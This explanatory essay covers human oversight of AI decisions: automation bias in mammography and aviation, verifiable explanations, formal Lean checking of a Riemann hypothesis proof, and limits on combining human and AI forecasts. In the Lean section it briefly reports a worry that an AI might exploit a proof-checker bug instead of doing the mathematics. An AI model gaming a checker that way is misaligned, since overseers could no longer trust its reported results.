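# What People Can Check When They Decide Together with AI

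## What a person is asked to check in a shared decision

People usually keep the final say when they bring an AI system into a decision. A decision is joint when an AI system recommends or does something and a person has the final say or can step in. Human oversight is the person's work of noticing the system's errors and correcting or stopping them. Hospitals, banks and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it. How much protection it gives depends on what the person can find out before the decision takes effect.

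In breast cancer screening, a radiologist reads a mammogram, which consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or leave her until the next screening round. Suppose an AI program has already processed the images and recommends recall. It circles a small patch in the left breast and adds a one-sentence explanation that the patch has an irregular edge and does not appear on the previous mammogram. The hospital also has figures on the program's past performance.

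### The answer, the evidence, the reasoning and the record

The radiologist would most like to verify the answer, which here means finding out whether this woman has cancer. Verification is checking whether a particular answer is correct, as distinct from judging how good its source usually is. Whether she has cancer is the ground truth, the correct answer against which one can score the decision. A biopsy after a recall or a clear result at the next screening round may later establish it, but that is too late to help with the decision, so the radiologist has to rely on other checks in the reading room.

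One check is to look at the evidence the program cites. The radiologist can examine the circled patch and compare it with the previous mammogram. This is quick, and it will reveal if the program has circled nothing notable. But it covers only what the program marked. If the program classifies the scan as normal, it marks nothing, and the radiologist can check the result only by reading all four images from scratch, which is the work the program was supposed to reduce.

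The radiologist can also judge whether an irregular edge and a recent appearance justify a recall, much as they would judge a colleague's argument. It is harder to know whether the program reached its recommendation that way. An explanation is faithful if it gives what produced the AI's answer. An unfaithful explanation may still be medically sound, but the radiologist learns little from it about how the program will behave on the next scan.

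The radiologist can still check the past record. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). These results are a good reason to use such a program, but they describe radiologists and software working together over tens of thousands of women, and together they still missed about one cancer in five. The radiologist cannot learn from the results whether this woman has a cancer that the screening would miss.

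People mix these checks, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one they used. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a reading after they saw the AI's output. When they changed the grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, the reasons split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked until the AI drew their attention to it, trusting the AI over their own first judgement, and reasons that were unclear. When they changed only how confident they were, trust was the main reason. A trainee who looks again at the image has checked some evidence, while one who defers has relied on the program's record or reputation.

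### Who acts and who steps in

The amount of checking also depends on how the hospital divides the work. The program may only advise, in which case the radiologist reads the scan, sees the recommendation and then makes the decision. A radiologist who settles on a reading before seeing the recommendation can compare the two.

A radiologist working with an AI program may be asked to approve each action. For example, the program prepares a recall letter but doesn't send it until the radiologist clicks to approve it. Many AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, also stop for permission before certain steps. The person is asked a yes-or-no question each time, but yes is the default answer.

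In a third arrangement, the person monitors and intervenes. The program files most scans as normal by itself, and the radiologist watches the scans as they go through and can pull out any that looks wrong. Nothing prompts the radiologist to check a particular scan, so they have to notice on their own when one needs checking.

These distinctions are less clear in real screening programmes. In the Swedish trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore read every scan, but the AI's score determined whether a second one did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Much of that reduction came from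 dropping second readings, so one radiologist instead of two now has the chance to spot a tumour in a low-scoring scan.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the program circles a harmless patch and the radiologist recalls the woman because of it. An error of omission is missing something the program did not flag, as when the radiologist passes a scan with a tumour because the program did not mark it.

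Both happen with real mammograms. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined omissions, using an older program that marks suspicious areas. Twenty readers judged 60 cases, half of them cancers, and the researchers had picked cancers that the program tended to miss. The readers recalled 21% of the cancers that the program had left unmarked. Nineteen other readers, who saw the same films without the program, recalled 46% of them. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on film, the figures were 33% and 54%.

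The comparison is weakened because the researchers added the second group only after the first result surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random, though the two groups had similar experience and qualifications. All 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and the researchers did not tell them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, so they were relying on a past record that no longer applied. Alberdi and colleagues could not say whether readers had stopped searching early or had seen something and then dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

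The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment on errors of commission by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters had invented the suggestions, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not error rates in a clinic.

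Overreliance is broader than automation bias and means accepting wrong AI advice for any reason. A radiologist who searches the image carefully, misses the problem and accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied without automation bias. People can also judge one part of a case correctly and still follow wrong advice on another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainees saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. Underreliance is the opposite error, as when a radiologist overrules a program that is right about a tumour.

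Calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, lies between the two and means relying on the AI as much as its reliability on the case at hand warrants. Suppose the program is right on 95 of every 100 scans of a certain type, and the radiologist cannot tell which five are wrong. Accepting all 100 recommendations is then a sensible policy, yet five of the acceptances will count as overreliance once the biopsies come in. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a stricter definition, under which the person must be able to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. By that standard, the radiologist who accepts everything is merely complying, however good the results. To meet it, the radiologist needs something to check in the case itself, whereas an accurate record of the program's past performance is enough to meet the looser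 standard.

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose a radiologist alone would find 75 of 100 cancers and the program alone 80, with equal numbers of false alarms. A pair that finds 78 has improved on the radiologist, but the patients would have been better off with the program alone. The Swedish trial compared AI-supported screening with screening without AI. It had no group in which the program decided alone, so its results can't establish whether the pair achieved complementarity.

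### From control rooms to cockpits

These problems are older than present-day AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which was mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

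Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable in general. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". A radiologist faces the same problem when a program circles a patch where the radiologist can see nothing wrong. One remedy that Bainbridge considered was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

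In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Their paper, *Automation bias*, describes the bias as using automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment. Eighty students did a flight-like task on a computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed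 an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Their detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that the human reviewer catches, was therefore about 59% for unannounced events and 35% for wrong instructions.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But someone who followed the aid every time would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but got about five events wrong that the aid had got right. This technically meets the definition of complementarity, but the students with the aid outscored the aid alone by less than one event in a hundred.

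These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. This finding bears on a dispute about what automation bias is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one view that it is a mental shortcut and another that it is excessive trust. Skitka's students fit the shortcut view better, since they followed the aid despite underestimating it.

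In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They attributed disuse mainly to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the target is. They used a third term, abuse, for automating a job without regard for the effect on the people still doing it. The mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues studied shows how false alarms can also lead to misuse. It placed an average of about two marks per case, many of them on healthy tissue, so a mark meant little, and readers may have come to rely on the absence of marks instead.

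Lee and See (2004) drew this work together in *Trust in automation*. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. A hurried radiologist, for example, may follow a program without trusting it much. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It should also be specific, so a radiologist should trust a program that is good at finding lumps but poor at finding specks of calcium more for the lumps. Lee and See listed three grounds for trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Performance corresponds to the past record, and process comes close to the reasoning. Purpose is easy to overlook. The older mammography program was built to draw attention to areas worth a look, so a reader who took the absence of marks as a diagnosis was using it for something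 it wasn't designed to do.

### Ways of finding out

Researchers have studied these questions with very different methods. Computer scientists can prove when an answer is easier to check than to find. Such proofs hold for any checker, but only for tasks where a correct answer is exactly defined, and reading a mammogram is not such a task. Researchers can also use a mathematical model to calculate how much checking would be worth a radiologist's time, given the effort it takes and the program's reliability, but the result is only as good as the assumptions about how radiologists behave. Philosophers ask whether it is reasonable to rely on a partner one cannot check, and who is responsible for the outcome. They can establish by argument what would count as a good reason, but not how often people have one.

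Controlled experiments are the best way to learn what causes people to follow or ignore advice, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can plant errors. But the conditions are artificial. Planted errors are often far more common than real ones, and 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Researchers can test AI systems without human participants by changing something in the input and checking whether the system's stated reasoning reflects the change. These tests provide evidence about whether an explanation is faithful, but not about how a radiologist would interpret it.

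Observers of deployed systems see people doing real work under time pressure, but they usually don't know the correct answers and have no comparison group. Surveys record what people believe they do, and both the mammogram readers and Skitka's students misjudged the system they had just used. An auditor can check whether a hospital recorded when its radiologists overruled the system, and can also check whether they were right to do so if someone compared those decisions with the biopsy results.

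## When an answer is easier to check than to find

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits, without knowing how the solver did it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, built a theory of AI explanations on this difference. They argued that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Most research on explanations has instead tried to reveal how the AI reached its answer. On their account, that is useful to a developer looking for faults in a program, but seldom to a radiologist deciding about one patient. They even hold that for a single decision it matters little whether the explanation is faithful, and that a made-up justification will do if the person can use it to confirm the answer.

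### Mazes and certificates

The paper's main example is a maze task from experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An AI program answers yes or no to whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only the answer can accept it blindly or ignore it and solve the maze alone. Neither approach achieves complementarity, which means that the pair outperforms both the person and the program working alone. But if the program also draws a route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. A valid route proves that the maze can be solved, so the person has to solve it only when the route fails. The pair can then achieve complementarity, even if the program makes more mistakes than the person.

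The drawn route is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Fok and Weld compare it to the certificates of NP problems. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) possible colourings, and every known method of solving the problem can take exponentially long on the worst networks. The certificate is a finished colouring, which a computer can check by looking at each link once.

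The comparison is loose because mazes are slow for people to solve but easy for computers. A certificate's value in a joint decision depends on how much work it saves the person who has to check, so it need not be complete. Fok and Weld expect that a route covering 90% of the way to the exit would still help. Easier checking also gives people more reason to check.

A route can confirm only a "yes". If it runs through a wall, another route may still exist. If the program answers "no", it has no route to draw, much as the mammography program marks nothing on a scan that it classifies as normal. For a maze, a designer could have the program shade the entrance and every square reachable from it. The person would then check that the exit is unshaded and that no shaded square opens onto an unshaded one. This takes longer than tracing a route, but it proves that there is no way out. For the three-colour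 problem, computer scientists know of no short, easily checked proof that works for every network that cannot be coloured.

Fok and Weld also consider a program that helps a person find the nearest of a maze's three exits. The program names one exit and draws a route to it. The person can confirm that the route is sound and count its steps, but learns nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementarity, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would. They tested neither conjecture, and the second looks too generous. A drawn route proves only that an exit is *at most* that many steps away, and the program may have missed a shortcut to one of the other exits. To rule that out, the program could number every square with its distance from the entrance. If the numbers start at zero and never differ by more than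 one between adjoining squares, an exit numbered 40 must be at least 40 steps away. This is a valid certificate, but checking every square could take a person as much work as solving the maze.

### Passages and highlighted words

Outside puzzles, the same kind of explanation can help people check an answer in one task but not in another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and a program answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer, as long as the encyclopedia is reliable. Another program might label a film review as positive and highlight the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, the review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can see that the words of praise are there and are positive, but the right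 label depends on the rest of the review. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the same work as labeling it without the program.

Fok and Weld call this failure "plausible but wrong". The program gives a credible reason for a bad answer, so nothing alerts the person to the error. They call the opposite failure "right for the wrong reason". Suppose a program diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan but highlights a blemish outside the lung. The doctor has good reason to distrust the program, but the patient may still have cancer. To avoid rejecting a correct diagnosis, the doctor has to read the scan from scratch. Fok and Weld acknowledge that in some experiments explanations improved people's decisions by exposing glaring errors, but they think such cases are rare.

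Chance also limits what a judge can check. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as losing a job. Two defendants with identical files may turn out differently, and a judge cannot learn which of them will reoffend from any explanation drawn from the file. The judge can check how often the program's past predictions came true, but not whether its prediction about a particular defendant will.

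### How well the earlier experiments fit

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 results from 25 papers, noting whether each explanation enabled verification and whether the person and AI achieved complementarity. In 21 cases, the explanation did not enable verification and the pair did not achieve complementarity. Seventeen of those used feature importance, which shows how much each piece of information counted towards the AI's answer, on tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. In five cases, the explanation enabled verification and the pair achieved complementarity. The tasks were trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. In the remaining three cases, the pair achieved complementarity although the explanation did not enable verification. But people who saw only the AI's answers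 and confidence scores also achieved it, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The fit is almost perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and they give no scoring rule that someone unaware of the results could apply. Some classifications could have gone the other way. Two experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. People could discuss the AI's arguments with it in one experiment but not in the other. The table counts the arguments as verifiable in the first, which succeeded, and as unverifiable in the second, which failed. Perhaps discussion makes an argument easier to verify, or perhaps it helps for some other reason. The table also counts written rationales for logic puzzles as unverifiable, although logic puzzles have demonstrably right answers. The table is good evidence that feature importance seldom helps people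 decide, but much weaker evidence that the lack of verification is the reason. A better test would have independent raters judge the explanations before anyone ran the experiment, or would vary the difficulty of checking within a single task.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to suggest another reason for the failures. An ideal reasoner who already has the case file and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information about the case. People are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation can still help them get more out of the file. A route through a maze helps in this way, by showing people something they could have found themselves. A mark that leads a trainee radiologist to notice something they had overlooked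 can also improve a decision, even though it doesn't verify anything. If this analysis is right, explanations help most clearly when they let people verify an answer, but they can also help in other ways.

Hullman and colleagues also recommend calculating, before any experiment, how much better an ideal reasoner would do by using the details of each case than by making the same best guess every time. If the gain is small, no explanation could have helped much, and we learn little about explanations from a disappointing result. Some of the 21 failures may be of this kind.

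### Grading the choice or the result

Many researchers call reliance appropriate when the person accepts the AI's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, the AI recommends lending to both, and the loan officer agrees. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case but not in the second, even though the applications were identical.

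They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when the person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than the person would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, and that is a good decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

That expectation can rest on several kinds of information. A person who knows only their own and the AI's past records always defers to whichever has the better one, so the pair cannot outperform its better member. The pair can do better if the person also uses details of the case. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that it errs there. The AI's answer can also help. If a program rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its alarms and spend the time on the cases it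 cleared. Fok and Weld think the AI's explanation seldom helps further unless it lets the person verify the answer.

People who can tell when an AI is wrong may still decide badly, because rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. In the paper's example, two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. The AI's explanations let both people tell perfectly when it is right, so they accept its right answers and classify the other images themselves. Avery's expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Their results are 27 percentage points apart, although both have a detection rate of 100% and nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance.

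The sum is also correct only if Avery does equally well on the images the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI is right only on easy images that Avery would have classified correctly anyway, the pair scores 80%, the same as Avery alone.

### When one person can convince a group

Psychologists who study groups of people met this problem before there were AI advisers. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked when one member who has the right answer can win over the rest, and called such an answer demonstrable. As Fok and Weld report, there are four conditions:

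1. The group shares a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When mathematical problems met these conditions, a group needed only one member with the right answer to solve them. A maze with a drawn route meets all four conditions. A mammogram often fails the second, because four X-ray images may not contain enough information to settle whether a woman has cancer. Whether the third is met depends on the audience, since a radiologist can recognise a good argument about a scan that the patient could not follow. An AI program can fail the fourth by giving a correct answer without anything to show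 that it is correct.

Laughlin contrasted these "intellective" tasks with "judgmental" ones, such as matters of taste, where no answer is demonstrably correct and the group can only aim for agreement. Fok and Weld put predictions of reoffending and loan decisions in the judgmental group. This blurs a useful distinction, because a prediction of default, unlike a question of taste, has a correct answer, though it becomes known too late to inform the decision.

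### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the work of recognising a correct answer, which Laughlin's third condition requires of people. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

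On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, still certified the proof as correct the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program checked the whole proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

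Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein (2026) posted on *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* two days after the release still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why, which is the strongest case for checking without understanding. A readable proof can be harder to check. Torres writes that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it was posted, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

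People still had things to check in the Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written eight days before the release, lists questions to ask about any such proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors? Does it prove that statement and not an altered version? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

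Dozens of people compiled the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To answer the third question, the communities put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The last question had become more pressing during 2026, when AI models helped people find several bugs in other checkers and in Lean's kernel, the small core program that must accept every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes set theory, as most of mathematics does. Several checkers by different people also accepted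 Alpöge's proof, so a bug in only one of them could not have let a false proof through.

None of these programs can check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Lean's official manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain after its strictest check. Buzzard gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a valid proof would pass every check and people would think it proved more than it did.

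The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its one-line formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook, though the comparison also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody had adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts had examined it carefully.

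Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Lean code can also leave out a paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimated that this happened with about 38 of the 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not said that the code for those results stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

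A valid formal proof also does not show that the written explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, which factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for that argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem passed the check even though the written argument was still wrong. They also found that parts of OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow differ from its Lean version. They say the Lean check therefore cannot show that the written proof is right, though they do not claim it is wrong. Readers can ignore such differences if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check separately any step they want to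 reuse from the written argument.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, and the table shows roughly where the tasks discussed so far fall on it. Near the top, the AI's output makes the answer easy to check. In the middle, the person can check the answer only by redoing the task, and near the bottom, even redoing the task does not establish whether the answer is right.

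| Task and what the AI provides | What a person can check before deciding | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maze have a way out? The AI draws a route. | Every step of the route | Nothing, if the route is sound |
| Is the theorem true? The AI provides a formal proof of a short, familiar statement. | The statement, by reading it; the proof, by running checkers | Errors in the definitions or in every checker used |
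| Where was Einstein born? The AI cites a passage. | Whether the passage gives that answer | Whether the source is right |
| Is the theorem true? The AI provides a formal proof, but the statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions. | The proof, by running checkers; the definitions, by long expert reading | Whether the statement means what people think |
| Is the film review positive? The AI highlights words. | The whole review, by reading it | Little, but the AI has saved no work |
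| Which exit is nearest? The AI draws one route. | That the route is sound, and its length | Whether another exit is nearer, unless the person solves the maze |
| Does this woman have breast cancer? The AI circles a patch. | The patch, and the rest of the images by a full reading | Whether she has cancer, until a biopsy or later screening |
| Will this borrower default? The AI lists the factors that counted most. | Whether the facts in the file are right, and how often such predictions come true | The outcome, which depends partly on chance |
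| Which of two designs is more beautiful? The AI gives reasons. | Whether the reasons are persuasive | There is no correct answer to find |

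## Mathematical models of joint decisions and checking effort

A person who cannot verify an AI system's answer still has two opinions, their own and the AI's. Some mathematical models take both opinions as given and are used to find the best way to combine them. Others treat the person's checking effort as a choice and are used to calculate how much would be worthwhile.

### Two good forecasters who do worse together

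Suppose a loan officer and an AI program each estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank lends when repayment looks more likely than not. Both are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often applicants repay. For example, of the applicants the officer gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% repay. There are four types of applicant, but neither the officer nor the AI can tell all four apart.

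| Type | Share of applicants | Officer's prediction | AI's prediction | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 40% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Types A and B look the same to the officer, who gives both a 0.8 probability of repaying. This estimate is calibrated, because (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.8. The AI confuses C and D in the same way. Working alone, the officer lends to A, B and D and refuses C, and is right 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 82% of the time. The AI lends to B, C and D and is also right 82% of the time.

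The officer and the AI disagree about types A and C. If the bank follows whoever is more confident, meaning whoever's probability is further from 0.5, it follows the officer for type A and the AI for type C. It then lends to everyone and is right only 80% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.6 for both types and leads to the same decisions. With either rule, the pair does worse than either member alone, although neither is biased or overconfident.

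The officer's 0.8 is correct only as an average over types A and B. If the AI predicts 0.4, the applicant must be type A, and only 40% of type A applicants repay. A prediction can be calibrated over all the cases that receive it and still be far off in the cases where another person's or model's prediction differs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that every way of combining such predictions runs into this problem. They consider two or more agents who make calibrated predictions about a yes-or-no question, and they count the share of correct answers. Their theorem uses three definitions:

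- A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a yes or a no.
- A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent in every situation where the agents are calibrated.
- A strategy is non-collaborative if it always gives the same agent's answer, leaving aside predictions of exactly 0.5 and cases where another agent is certain.

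The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. This means that if a bank sometimes sides with the officer against the AI and sometimes with the AI against the officer, it will do worse than both of them for some population of applicants.

To see how the proof works, suppose the bank has studied the table and now lends only when both predictions are above 0.5. It refuses A and C, and its accuracy rises to 84%. Peng and colleagues' method produces a population for which this rule fails. Take 11 applicants:

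- Four will repay. The officer gives them 0.8 and the AI gives them 0.4.
- One will not repay. The officer gives 0.8 and the AI gives 0.
- Six will not repay. The officer gives them 0 and the AI gives them 0.4.

Both forecasters are calibrated, since four of the five applicants the officer rates at 0.8 repay, as do four of the ten the AI rates at 0.4. The officer is right about ten of the 11 applicants. The AI would refuse everyone, as the bank's rule does, so each is right about seven. If we add 11 more applicants with the officer's and the AI's predictions swapped, the officer and the AI are each right about 17 of the 22, and the rule is right about 14.

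The general proof follows the same steps. If a strategy is not tied to one agent, then for each agent, the strategy overrules that agent at some combination of predictions. Peng and colleagues build a population for each agent in which overruling that agent is a mistake, then mix the populations.

The exception is an agent who is certain. A calibrated agent who predicts exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so another agent's disagreement is no reason to doubt the answer. A prediction of 0.95 isn't enough, because it may be far from calibrated in the cases where the other agent disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Someone who has traced a valid route through a maze has this kind of certainty, but a radiologist seldom does. A radiologist who feels certain but is sometimes wrong is not calibrated, so the exception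 does not apply.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that a given rule fails on some population, but not that a bank is likely to encounter such a population. It covers only rules that use the probabilities alone, whereas a loan officer can open the file again. It also depends on counting right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues point out that if one scores the probabilities by their squared error instead, averaging is never worse than the worse forecaster. In the loan example, averaging leads to the worst lending decisions even though its mean squared error is 0.13, against 0.14 for each forecaster alone.

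### What the pair needs to know

Peng and colleagues find two conditions under which people have combined predictions successfully, one of which is independence. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But if a loan officer and an AI program read the same file, the same details may well mislead both.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the errors of the person and the AI are correlated beyond a critical level, no way of combining their answers achieves complementarity. On two image-labelling datasets, the correlations between the team accuracy its formulas predicted and the observed accuracy were 0.94 and 0.91. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real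 forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

People may also overlook the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Suppose a loan officer starts with even odds, reads a file that points to an 80% chance of repayment, and then learns that the AI also estimates 80%. If the AI had used separate evidence, the officer could multiply the odds, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI read the same file in the same way, the chance of repayment is still 80%.

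The other condition is data that records both parties' predictions together with the outcomes. A bank that has recorded what happened whenever the officer predicted 0.8 and the AI predicted 0.4 knows that 40% of those applicants repaid. It can then refuse such applicants with good reason and reach 84%. Separate track records would not reveal this, however long they were, because the officer's and the AI's are equally good. Similarly, the published performance of a mammography program does not show whether the radiologist or the program should prevail when they disagree. Joint records also show where the AI can be expected to do better than the person, which is the knowledge that strategy-graded reliance requires.

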